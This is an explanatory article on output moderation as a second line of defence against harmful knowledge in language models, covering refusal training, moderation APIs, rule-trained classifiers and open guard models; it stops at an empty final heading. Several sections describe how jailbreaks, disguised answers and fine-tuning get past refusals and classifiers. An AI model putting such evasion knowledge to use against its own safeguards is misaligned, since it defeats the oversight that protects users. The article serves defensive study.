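# Output moderation as a second line of defence against harmful knowledge in language models

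## Refusal training, output moderation and the knowledge in the weights

In output moderation, a separate system checks a language model's answers before or while they reach the user. Companies that offer language models to the public use it chiefly to stop answers that would give real help to someone planning serious harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. It normally backs up an earlier safeguard, refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls safeguards built into the model a first line of defence and external safeguards that operate during use a second. Providers need both because of how models learn.

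### How a model comes to hold harmful knowledge

A developer trains a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more probable. A model that has processed many documents about Angela Merkel will complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", because weights that produce this word predict the training text better than weights that do not. The model learns virology the same way, without anyone entering the facts by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model trained on virology papers might give better help with potentially harmful tasks in biology.

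Leaving dangerous documents out of the training data is difficult because much of the relevant text is ordinary and valuable. Knowledge is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of scanning software for vulnerabilities, which defenders do to repair their own code but which can also be the first step of an attack. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) points out that hazardous and benign knowledge in fields such as virology and chemical synthesis share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so a list of forbidden words cannot separate them. A model may also assemble a harmful ability from harmless parts. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation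 techniques.

A trained model does not keep its knowledge of virology in a separate file that someone could delete. It processes text in a stack of successive layers. One line of research, which *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) summarises, treats certain components of these layers as a kind of memory that takes in a pattern, such as a name, and returns an associated fact. Researchers have edited single facts in these components. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested how localised such facts are, using 2,000 sentences like the Merkel one for each of two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run). They ran each sentence through the model and, in chosen layers, replaced the internal values for the name with values from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If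 the model still produced "German", retrieving the fact had not required those layers.

Hochman and colleagues skipped as many layers as they could to find the smallest set that still worked, which averaged about six layers in one model and eight in the other. When they continued the search into deeper layers, they found a second, different route to the same fact in roughly 80% of cases. They call the idea that facts are stored in specific layers simplistic. They leave open whether a model uses the backup routes in normal operation, since they saw them only under intervention. Even so, the existence of these routes is a problem for anyone trying to remove a fact. A person's mother tongue is also about as simple as a fact can be, and a practical skill that draws on hundreds of facts is presumably even harder to isolate.

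### Absent, declined, intercepted

Suppose a provider decides that no user may learn Merkel's mother tongue from its chatbot. It can aim for any of three states.

The knowledge can be **absent** from the weights if the developer removes every document that mentions it before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an experiment in which a chain of automatic filters removed documents containing stand-ins for knowledge about biological threats. Even after filtering, a model can infer a missing fact from related ones. If it has learned that Merkel grew up in East Germany and led the German government, it will guess that she is German. A developer can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, true removal often means changing all the weights, and many methods only suppress the output instead. Further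 training can bring removed knowledge back, and a user can supply the missing material in the conversation.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline to use knowledge that remains in its weights. The weights still support the completion "German", but the model responds that it cannot discuss the matter.

In output moderation, the model writes an answer, such as "Her mother tongue is German", and another system intercepts it. A classifier, which is a model that assigns a text to a category, flags the answer, and the provider's software withholds it. The user may see much the same apology as when a model refuses, even though the model did answer.

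The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "capability limitation" for safeguards that aim to leave the model without the knowledge, "behavioural alignment" for those that train it to decline, and "detection and intervention" for those that intercept harmful exchanges. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) instead group safeguards by when the developer intervenes. Refusal training and unlearning fall into the same group because both are applied after the main training. This grouping is useful because modest further training can undo both, but it hides the fact that only unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from the weights.

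### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

The simplest form of refusal training trains the model further on example conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request. In another common form, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their preferences as a reward for training the model. Both procedures adjust the weights until refusals become the likely response to certain requests, but neither rewards removing the underlying knowledge. A model that has stored Merkel's mother tongue but refuses to state it scores as well as a model that never learned it.

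The way refusals break down also suggests that refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights. The Frontier Model Forum reports that training on a few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs can be enough to undo refusal training. So small a set could hardly teach a model a scientific field, so the answers that reappear must come largely from knowledge the model already had. Refusals also weaken after further training on harmless data, which is stronger evidence because such data contain no hazardous answers to learn. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) relates this weakening to the brittleness of safety training.

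Lee and colleagues trained a model to refuse hazardous questions but to answer the same questions when a special marker preceded them, so that it kept the knowledge while learning to refuse. The provider controls the marker and leaves it out in normal service. On a model with 14 billion weights, they compared this method with plain refusal training, using questions that call for a free-form answer. With plain refusal training, the model refused 94.7% of the hazardous questions, but also 48.2% of the questions in an ordinary virology test. With the marker method, the figures were 87.9% and 30.1%. In a further experiment with 24 training runs, models that retained more of the hazardous material tended to confine their refusals more closely to hazardous questions, though with many exceptions (a rank correlation of 0.54). Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the knowledge in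 the model and control when it comes out. As they acknowledge, this only makes sense while the provider holds the weights. It also makes safety depend heavily on that control working.

### A layer that fails separately

Users can get past a model's refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their success rate as falling but still relatively high. An output check offers a second chance to stop a harmful answer because it is a separately trained model and because it reads the answer rather than the request. However a user disguises the request, the answer usually has to contain the harmful information to be useful to an attacker.

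How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the basic arithmetic, in which the miss rates of independent layers multiply. If refusal training fails on 10% of harmful requests and the output check misses 10% of harmful answers, only 1% get through both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two layers facing the same input, with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

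P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. At ρ = 0, the formula reduces to the product of the two failure rates. At ρ = 0.5, the 1% in the example rises to 5.5%, a little over half the 10% that one layer alone would let through.

Measurements suggest that the correlation is often well above zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small, weakly protected open-weight model. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, multiplying the safeguards' individual miss rates underestimated the combined system's miss rate. One safeguard still provided most of the protection. It was a guard model, a language model trained as a safety classifier for another model, and it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, though a second kind of attack still succeeded 19% of the time.

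Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that a model and its monitors tend to fail on the same harmful requests even without an attacker. Karne tested a model and seven monitors on 647 harmful requests in several wordings. The monitors were up to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the model refused as one that it answered, and 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. The model and monitors seem to rely on similar cues in the wording. But these monitors judged the request or the model's internal state on reading it, so the result counts most heavily against checks on the input. If anything, it strengthens the case for checking the answer too.

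### The path of one request

A request to a well-protected chatbot passes through these stages:

request → input check → model → output check → user, with stored records → later review

Each stage works from different information.

| Stage | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The request, often with the earlier conversation | The answer, which does not exist yet |
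| Model | The request, the conversation, the provider's instructions, everything in the weights | Who the user really is, and why they ask |
| Output check | The answer, whole or in part; in some designs also the request or the model's internal activations | What the user will do with the answer |
| Later review | Stored conversations, sometimes across many days and accounts | Whatever the provider did not keep |

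The activations in the third row are the intermediate values a model computes while processing text. Providers vary in how much of this information they pass to the output check. In the Merkel case, a request for her first language might get the one-word answer "German". A check that receives only this word has no basis for flagging it, but one that also receives the question can decide easily. Dual use is a problem at every stage, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same request and receive the same answer.

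Only the first three stages can stop an answer before it reaches the user. In later review, people or slower automatic systems go through the records, which can reveal patterns that no single exchange shows. This requires the provider to keep users' conversations, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as a serious privacy concern. Providers rely on the stages to different degrees. Anthropic, for example, lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring among its safeguards.

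### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and the provider picks a threshold and flags any text that scores at or above it. A false positive is a harmless text that is flagged, and a false negative is a harmful text that is not. The counts below are invented and describe 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
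| Harmful answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 of 200, or 0.40. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 0.80. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.53. It is low if either measure is low. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%.

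That rate is low, but precision is only 0.40 because harmful answers are rare. If only one answer in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would produce about 150 false positives for every harmful answer it caught. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the texts were harmful. Karne avoids this problem by setting every monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of a pool of 10,000 harmless prompts, and then comparing recall.

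Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer harmless answers but miss more harmful ones. Suppose a higher setting flags 60 of the 100 harmful answers and only 20 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 0.75 and recall drops to 0.60. F1 improves from 0.53 to 0.67, even though the number of harmful answers reaching users doubles from 20 to 40.

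## How a moderation API scores an answer

A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's language model often has no classifier of its own. It can instead use a moderation API, an online service that takes a text and returns scores for several kinds of harmful content. OpenAI launched one in August 2022. It was free, but only for monitoring content from OpenAI's own API (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). It is still free, and developers now use it more widely. The speech company ElevenLabs, for example, uses it to scan what its audio products generate (OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024).

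### What a developer sends and gets back

A call to the service names a moderation model, normally `omni-moderation-latest`, and contains text, images of up to 20 MB, or both. The model does not classify audio. In the developer guide, OpenAI's *Moderation*, the result has these parts:

- `flagged` is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful, and false otherwise.
- `categories` gives a separate true or false for each of thirteen categories.
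- `category_scores` gives a number between 0 and 1 for each category, which expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs there.
- `category_applied_input_types` shows whether a score applies to the text, the image or both.

The guide includes a result for a single frame from a war film. Violence scores 0.86 and is marked true, graphic violence scores 0.38 and is marked false, and every other score is below 0.003. `flagged` is true because one category is true. The guide does not state the thresholds used for these decisions.

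Six of the thirteen categories are broad, and the other seven are narrower versions of them.

| Broad category | What it covers | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | harassment/threatening |
| hate | Hate based on race, gender, religion and similar characteristics | hate/threatening |
| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | illicit/violent |
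| self-harm | Promotion, encouragement or depiction of self-harm | self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | sexual/minors |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | violence/graphic |

The model scores images only for violence, self-harm and adult sexual content. For an image without text, it returns 0 in the remaining seven categories, so a zero there does not mean the image is safe. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known child sexual abuse material to this model. Since 16 November 2026, OpenAI has offered approved organisations a separate classifier for such images, according to its *Changelog*.

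### Scores inside the generation call

Until June 2026, a developer who wanted to check a model's answer had to send it to the moderation service in a second call. On 4 June, OpenAI added an option to generate and check an answer in a single call. If the developer includes a `moderation` setting in the request to the language model, the response contains the answer and separate moderation results for the request and the answer.

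This option does not block anything. OpenAI writes in the guide that the model "still generates normally" and tells developers to review the results before showing the answer to a user. In *New feature*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that the option does not stop harmful requests from reaching the model. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff confirmed this and recommended using the separate moderation endpoint to screen requests beforehand.

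If a moderation step fails, the result contains an error in place of scores. An application that treats a missing flag as a clean result would then show unchecked answers, so the developer has to test for the error first. Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. The moderation scores arrive only after the full answer is available, and by then the user may have read it. Stopping an answer midway requires a different kind of classifier.

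A refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. OpenAI therefore advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block automatically. The guide does not state whether the moderation model receives the request when it scores the answer, which would matter for a one-word answer like "German" in the Merkel example. A developer who uses the separate endpoint can provide that context by submitting the question and answer together as one text.

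When a language model uses outside software tools, the check covers what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, if these appear in the conversation. It does not cover the tools' names and descriptions, or the templates that set their input format.

Developers also have to watch for changes in the moderation model. When OpenAI introduced the current model in September 2024, it described the scores as calibrated, meaning that they correspond more closely to the probability that a text violates the policy. It also expected the scores to be much more consistent across future versions. But in the guide of November 2026, OpenAI cautions that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies built on particular scores may need recalibration.

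### From scores to a decision

Suppose a hardware shop runs a chatbot on an OpenAI model and requests moderation scores in the same call. A customer has lost the key to his shed's padlock and asks how to remove the lock, and the model explains how. In this invented example, the service returns the following scores, and scores below 0.01 in the other nine categories.

| | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
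| `flagged` | false | true |
| illicit | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| illicit/violent | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| self-harm/instructions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| violence | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The shop's software first checks that both results contain scores and not errors, then finds that the service has flagged the answer. If the shop blocked every flagged answer, this customer would get an apology instead of an answer the shop is happy to give, so the shop has written its own rules. The software withholds any answer that scores 0.80 or more for illicit content, sends those from 0.50 up to 0.80 to an employee, and shows the rest. For self-harm/instructions, it withholds any answer that scores 0.20 or more and displays a helpline number, because a miss there would be much worse than a false positive. The padlock answer scores 0.58, so an employee reads the conversation and releases the answer.

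If the model had instead refused with a sentence about breaking into other people's sheds, the refusal might have scored 0.52, and the employee would have had to review it even though it was harmless. If OpenAI upgrades the moderation model and the original padlock answer now scores 0.83, the software withholds it, although neither the answer nor the shop's policy has changed. The shop can catch such shifts by keeping past answers that its staff have judged and rescoring them whenever the moderation model changes.

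### What the published accuracy figures measure

The shop's thresholds can work well only if harmful answers tend to score higher than harmless ones. OpenAI measures this with the area under the precision-recall curve. Each threshold gives one pair of precision and recall values, like the two pairs in the earlier example of 10,000 answers. The curve plots these pairs for every threshold, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. The area under it is 1 for a classifier that scores every harmful text above every harmless one.

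In practice, one common way to calculate the area is as a sum. Going down the list of texts from the highest score to the lowest, with Pₖ and Rₖ as the precision and recall after the k-th text and R₀ = 0, it is

area ≈ Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

Only harmful texts add to the area, because recall does not rise at a harmless one. For example, suppose three of ten answers are harmful, and they have the highest, third-highest and sixth-highest scores. Precision at these points is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and recall rises by a third each time. The area is (1 + 0.67 + 0.50) ÷ 3, or about 0.72.

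An area of 0.72 is roughly the classifier's average precision over all levels of recall, not the share of texts it classifies correctly. On a given test, the area depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a developer cannot use it to choose a threshold. Like precision, it depends on how common harmful texts are in the test. A classifier that assigns scores at random gets an area roughly equal to the share of harmful texts, which is 0.30 in this example but would be 0.01 if one text in a hundred were harmful.

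OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area for every category, for text only.

| Broad category | Area | Narrower category | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.950 | sexual/minors | 0.872 |
| violence | 0.875 | violence/graphic | 0.822 |
| self-harm | 0.841 | self-harm/intent | 0.826 |
| | | self-harm/instructions | 0.673 |
| harassment | 0.832 | harassment/threatening | 0.637 |
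| hate | 0.790 | hate/threatening | 0.711 |
| illicit | 0.747 | illicit/violent | 0.725 |

OpenAI published this sheet in June 2026 but ran the evaluation in September 2024, when it released the model, using public data available at the time. The figures therefore do not reflect answers from newer language models.

### Why instructions score lower

The categories closest to harmful knowledge are illicit, illicit/violent and self-harm/instructions, because they concern practical help. They rank ninth, tenth and twelfth of the thirteen. This may be partly because they have fewer harmful examples in the test data. That would be consistent with the table, where every narrower category scores below the broad category it belongs to. The sheet does not give the number of examples in each category, so the size of this effect is unknown.

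Rarity is probably not the whole explanation. Illicit is a broad category, yet it has the lowest score of the six. Self-harm/instructions also scores far below self-harm/intent, although both are narrower categories. Texts often express an intention to self-harm in recognisable words, but instructions may be written in the neutral style of a manual, and a classifier has to infer what they would enable someone to do.

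Specialist language makes this harder. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misrepresenting that risk. A general classifier may not flag it. Choi and colleagues trained a classifier on material from finance, medicine and law, built around 2,646 technical terms, and tested it on 2,275 examples annotated by experts in these fields. It outperformed WildGuard, a strong general classifier, by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on answers. The test favours their classifier somewhat, since they built the training data and test examples as parts of one dataset. But the larger margin on answers suggests that specialist knowledge matters more for moderating answers than for moderating requests.

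Another possible explanation is that the two illicit categories were new when OpenAI measured them. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained the first version of OpenAI's service. Its eight categories covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, along with severe forms of the first three. None was defined by whether a text gives practical instructions. OpenAI added the illicit categories only with its September 2024 model.

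Training a model to detect a new category requires examples, which are hard to find in ordinary traffic. In a sample of user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. They therefore used active learning. They had the current model score a large random batch of real traffic, then gave human annotators a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores and texts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. They retrained the model on the new labels and repeated the process. In a test, about 40% of the texts selected by active learning belonged to at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

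For categories with almost no real examples, the team had the language model GPT-3 write synthetic ones, which noticeably improved the classifier. They also built 69,000 examples from templates to stop the classifier from treating the mere mention of certain groups as hateful. On a validation set drawn from real traffic, adding these to about 90,000 public examples raised the area for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. The area for self-harm, which the templates did not target, rose only from 0.063 to 0.086. When the team then added 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic, the area reached 0.843 for hate and 0.621 for self-harm.

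### No category for biological or chemical weapons

None of the thirteen categories is specific to biological or chemical weapons. Training such a category in the same way would be difficult, because real examples are presumably even rarer than threats and few annotators could judge them. Some developers have instead used written rules to build separate classifiers for this kind of knowledge.

An answer that helps someone build such a weapon may still fall under illicit/violent, which covers advice on illicit acts that refers to violence or to procuring a weapon. Some tests of moderation systems do include these weapons. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers on eleven categories of harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best systems detected 93% to 96% of the harmful samples across all categories combined.

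The result is less reassuring than it looks because Waibl and colleagues used only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests. They left out borderline ones, such as a virologist's legitimate question or an attacker's question phrased like one. They also did not check whether the harmful answers in their separate test of outputs were factually correct, since they consider this outside a moderation system's task. A system can therefore do well in these tests by recognising a dangerous topic, even if it cannot tell a working procedure from a useless one.

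### Services that block by default

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, differs from OpenAI's moderation service by running classifiers on both the request and the answer and acting on the results itself. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, Microsoft blocks content rated medium or high, though customers can change this. Medium-severity violence includes instructions for violent acts that could cause individual or mass harm, and high-severity self-harm includes suicide methods, so the default settings should block both.

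If Microsoft's filter blocks a request, the application receives an error. If it blocks an answer, the application normally receives no text, only a marker that the filter intervened. With streaming, the user sees the answer up to the point where the filter stops it. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered and attaches an error message to the response, which developers can check for.

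Google's Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, but they are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. In *Safety settings*, Google justifies this default by citing the models' inherent safety, which in effect means relying on the first line of defence. If a developer turns a filter on and it blocks an answer, the application receives an error and none of the text.

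These filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, not on how much harm it could do. Google illustrates the difference with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability, although many people would consider the second more severe. This is a serious limitation for harmful knowledge, because the answer that could do the most damage may get a low probability of being unsafe.

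On Google Cloud, developers can set the filter to use both probability and severity. Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a sample result in which a blocked answer has a probability score of 0.95 (high) and a severity score of 0.43 (medium) for dangerous content. Google does not update these adjustable filters for released model versions, so a developer who stays on one version avoids the recalibration that OpenAI's service may require but gets no improvements to the filter.

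According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, every Gemini model also has fixed safeguards that cover all requests and answers and target the most serious harms, including cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and the exploitation of children. Developers cannot adjust these safeguards or switch them off.

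## Training a classifier on written rules

The topic of an answer doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. Suppose the hardware shop's chatbot explains in one conversation that cheap padlocks are easy to open because their parts fit loosely, and in another gives the tool, the movement and the order of steps for opening a particular lock. Both answers use much the same words, but only the instructions would help a thief. A chemistry textbook and a usable procedure for making a weapon can differ in the same way.

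Labellers for *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) give 1 to an answer with detailed guidance for a harmful act and 0 to a refusal or a safe alternative. They give 0.5 to an answer that shows willingness to help but lacks concrete steps, and also to harmless advice that someone could misuse. Classifiers tend to miss these differences because they learn wording more easily than usefulness. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, found them overly sensitive to superficial wording. Developers therefore need training examples in which the wording does not reveal the correct label.

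### From rules to examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic produces such examples from written rules, called a constitution. The published rules concern chemical weapons. The harmful part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on them. The harmless part is much longer and has three groups.

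| Group of harmless rules | Examples | What a classifier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | School laboratory procedures, cleaning products, very basic or vague information about chemical weapons | The topic alone does not make a text harmful |
| Harmful, but not chemistry | Counterfeiting money, phishing | The task is to detect one danger, not wrongdoing in general |
| Harmless and not chemistry | Purifying natural gas, getting access to a college laboratory | Words that also occur in the harmful rules are not enough |

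Anthropic then had a language model write requests for every category, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary chatbot would refuse much of this work, so the team used a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to assist users but not to avoid harm. Another model removed any remaining refusals. Because the helpful-only model was told what kind of text to write, each text already had a label. Anthropic also didn't have to search real traffic for rare examples, unlike OpenAI, which did so for its moderation service.

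The team next varied the examples without changing their meaning. They translated and paraphrased them, changed the instructions that accompany a conversation, rewrote texts in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined these changes. A classifier trained on the same content in many forms is less likely to rely on any one of them. The team also added harmless texts, which came from contractors rather than customer conversations.

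More training data did not always help. For a prototype, the team had a model invent new attacks and added these to the training set. They left such attacks out of the later chemical-weapons version because the process also produced supposedly harmless examples that were too close to what the rules defined as harmful, which made the boundary between the two less clear.

### Training and calibration

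Anthropic trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier produces a score after every token (a word or part of a word), which allows the provider to stop an answer midway. Each training text has a label y, which is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. For a score p, the training procedure calculates a penalty called binary cross-entropy:

penalty = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

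The penalty is 0.11 for a harmful answer that scores 0.9 and 2.30 for one that scores 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty, so it corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

Sharma and colleagues got the best results when they started from a model that had received no safety training. Safety training probably teaches a model to treat a broader range of content as harmful, such as every discussion of explosives, which conflicts with narrow rules about chemical weapons.

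The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

This procedure explains why the harmless rules also help against attackers. Training on examples made from these rules improved robustness by more than 40%. Without them, a classifier probably gives harmless texts higher scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to stay within the limits, and more of the harmful texts then fall below it.

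### Results under attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automatic grader compared each answer with those of a helpful-only model and accepted it if it scored at least half as high for detail. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

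Sharma and colleagues found that the grader also did not always distinguish general knowledge from information someone could act on, which is the central difficulty. Some participants scored well by asking less harmful questions or by getting very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected points.

For the improved version, Anthropic trained classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that in a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts, the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The team had discarded prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model, so the 86% is not typical of jailbreaks in general.

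The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (about 19 conversations), a difference that was not statistically significant. But a working chemist would be wrongly flagged much more often than the average user. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

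They also raised computing costs by 23.7%, mostly through checking requests. In the traffic sample behind the estimate, the average request, with its accompanying text, had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The answer classifier therefore processed only about 3% of the two classifiers' combined text.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who succeeded on at least one question together spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. Some successful strategies disguised the answer's content, which exploits a classifier that reads only the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*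 presents the 2026 successor, which reads the request and answer together.

Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

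Even an imperfect filter may make a long project much harder. Sharma and colleagues consider a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful participant, they also assume that a guarded model gives full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The attacker's chance of completing the process is then about 100,000 times lower than with an unguarded model. This figure depends heavily on assuming that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets no second attempts. They acknowledge that a real attacker could often recover from an error by asking again.

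### Open guard models

A company that cannot train its own classifier can download a guard model. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Meta's Llama Guard of 2023, a language model that classifies requests and answers against a list of risks. Most of its successors also judge complete answers, as IBM's guard model does in Clark's developer tutorial, *LLM content moderation example with Granite Guardian*.

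The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a later family of guard models, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained on 1.19 million examples. The team paired unsafe requests with safe ones of similar form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the models would not treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. It generated unsafe answers using models without safety training, much as Anthropic did.

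Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. To find controversial texts, its developers split the training data in half. They trained a strict and a lenient model on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and had both models judge the other half. They labelled a text controversial if the two models disagreed. A deployer can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Qwen3Guard also reports whether an answer is a refusal. This helps with flagged refusals, a problem for users of OpenAI's moderation service.

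A separate version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, classifies an answer as the model writes it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) applies the constitution-based approach to an open-weight guard model.

The Qwen team compared guard models on seven English test sets of answers. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100 for three of them and the average over all seven. All Qwen3Guard rows use strict mode.

| Guard model | Weights (billions) | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average of seven |
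|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 65.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 83.6 |

The largest model has the lowest average, and the smallest comes second. The Qwen team ran the comparison, which may have favoured its own models, but even among the other four, the average falls as model size increases.

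Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when they have the same name. Three papers use the same underlying results to calculate an average for the larger Qwen3Guard model, but each reports a different figure. The Qwen team gets 83.9 by picking the better mode for each test. Zaratiana and colleagues report 84.1, using four of the tests. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6, using six.

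Some papers also calculate F1 for harmful texts only, while others use macro-F1, which averages the F1 for harmful texts with the F1 for harmless ones. Zaratiana and colleagues say they use macro-F1, yet their figures for older models are identical to those in the Qwen report, so it is unclear whether the 82.7 they report for their own model, which has only 0.3 billion weights, is on the same scale. Scores also depend on the testing software. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that one guard model has an F1 of 0.756 for answers in one test set-up and 0.671 in another, a gap more than twice the difference between WildGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard model in the table.

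### Recognising an answer is easier than writing it

A small classifier can recognise a dangerous answer that it could not have written, because the answer supplies the knowledge. A model writing a working procedure has to produce every important detail from its own weights, and one mistake may ruin the result. The classifier only needs to detect signs of usable instructions in existing text, such as quantities, conditions and an order of steps. In the Merkel example, a classifier that has not learned her mother tongue can still recognise that the sentence "Her mother tongue is German" gives that information.

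Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained from the small Haiku model stopped more jailbreaks, caused fewer extra refusals and used less computation than the larger Sonnet model given only instructions to act as a classifier. The same was true when Sonnet could reason first or was given 32 worked examples.

Larger classifiers still do better on borderline text. A classifier that cannot follow graduate-level chemistry has to rely on surface features, which probably explains many of the false positives on GPQA. When Sharma and colleagues held robustness constant, larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives.

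### Policies supplied at run time

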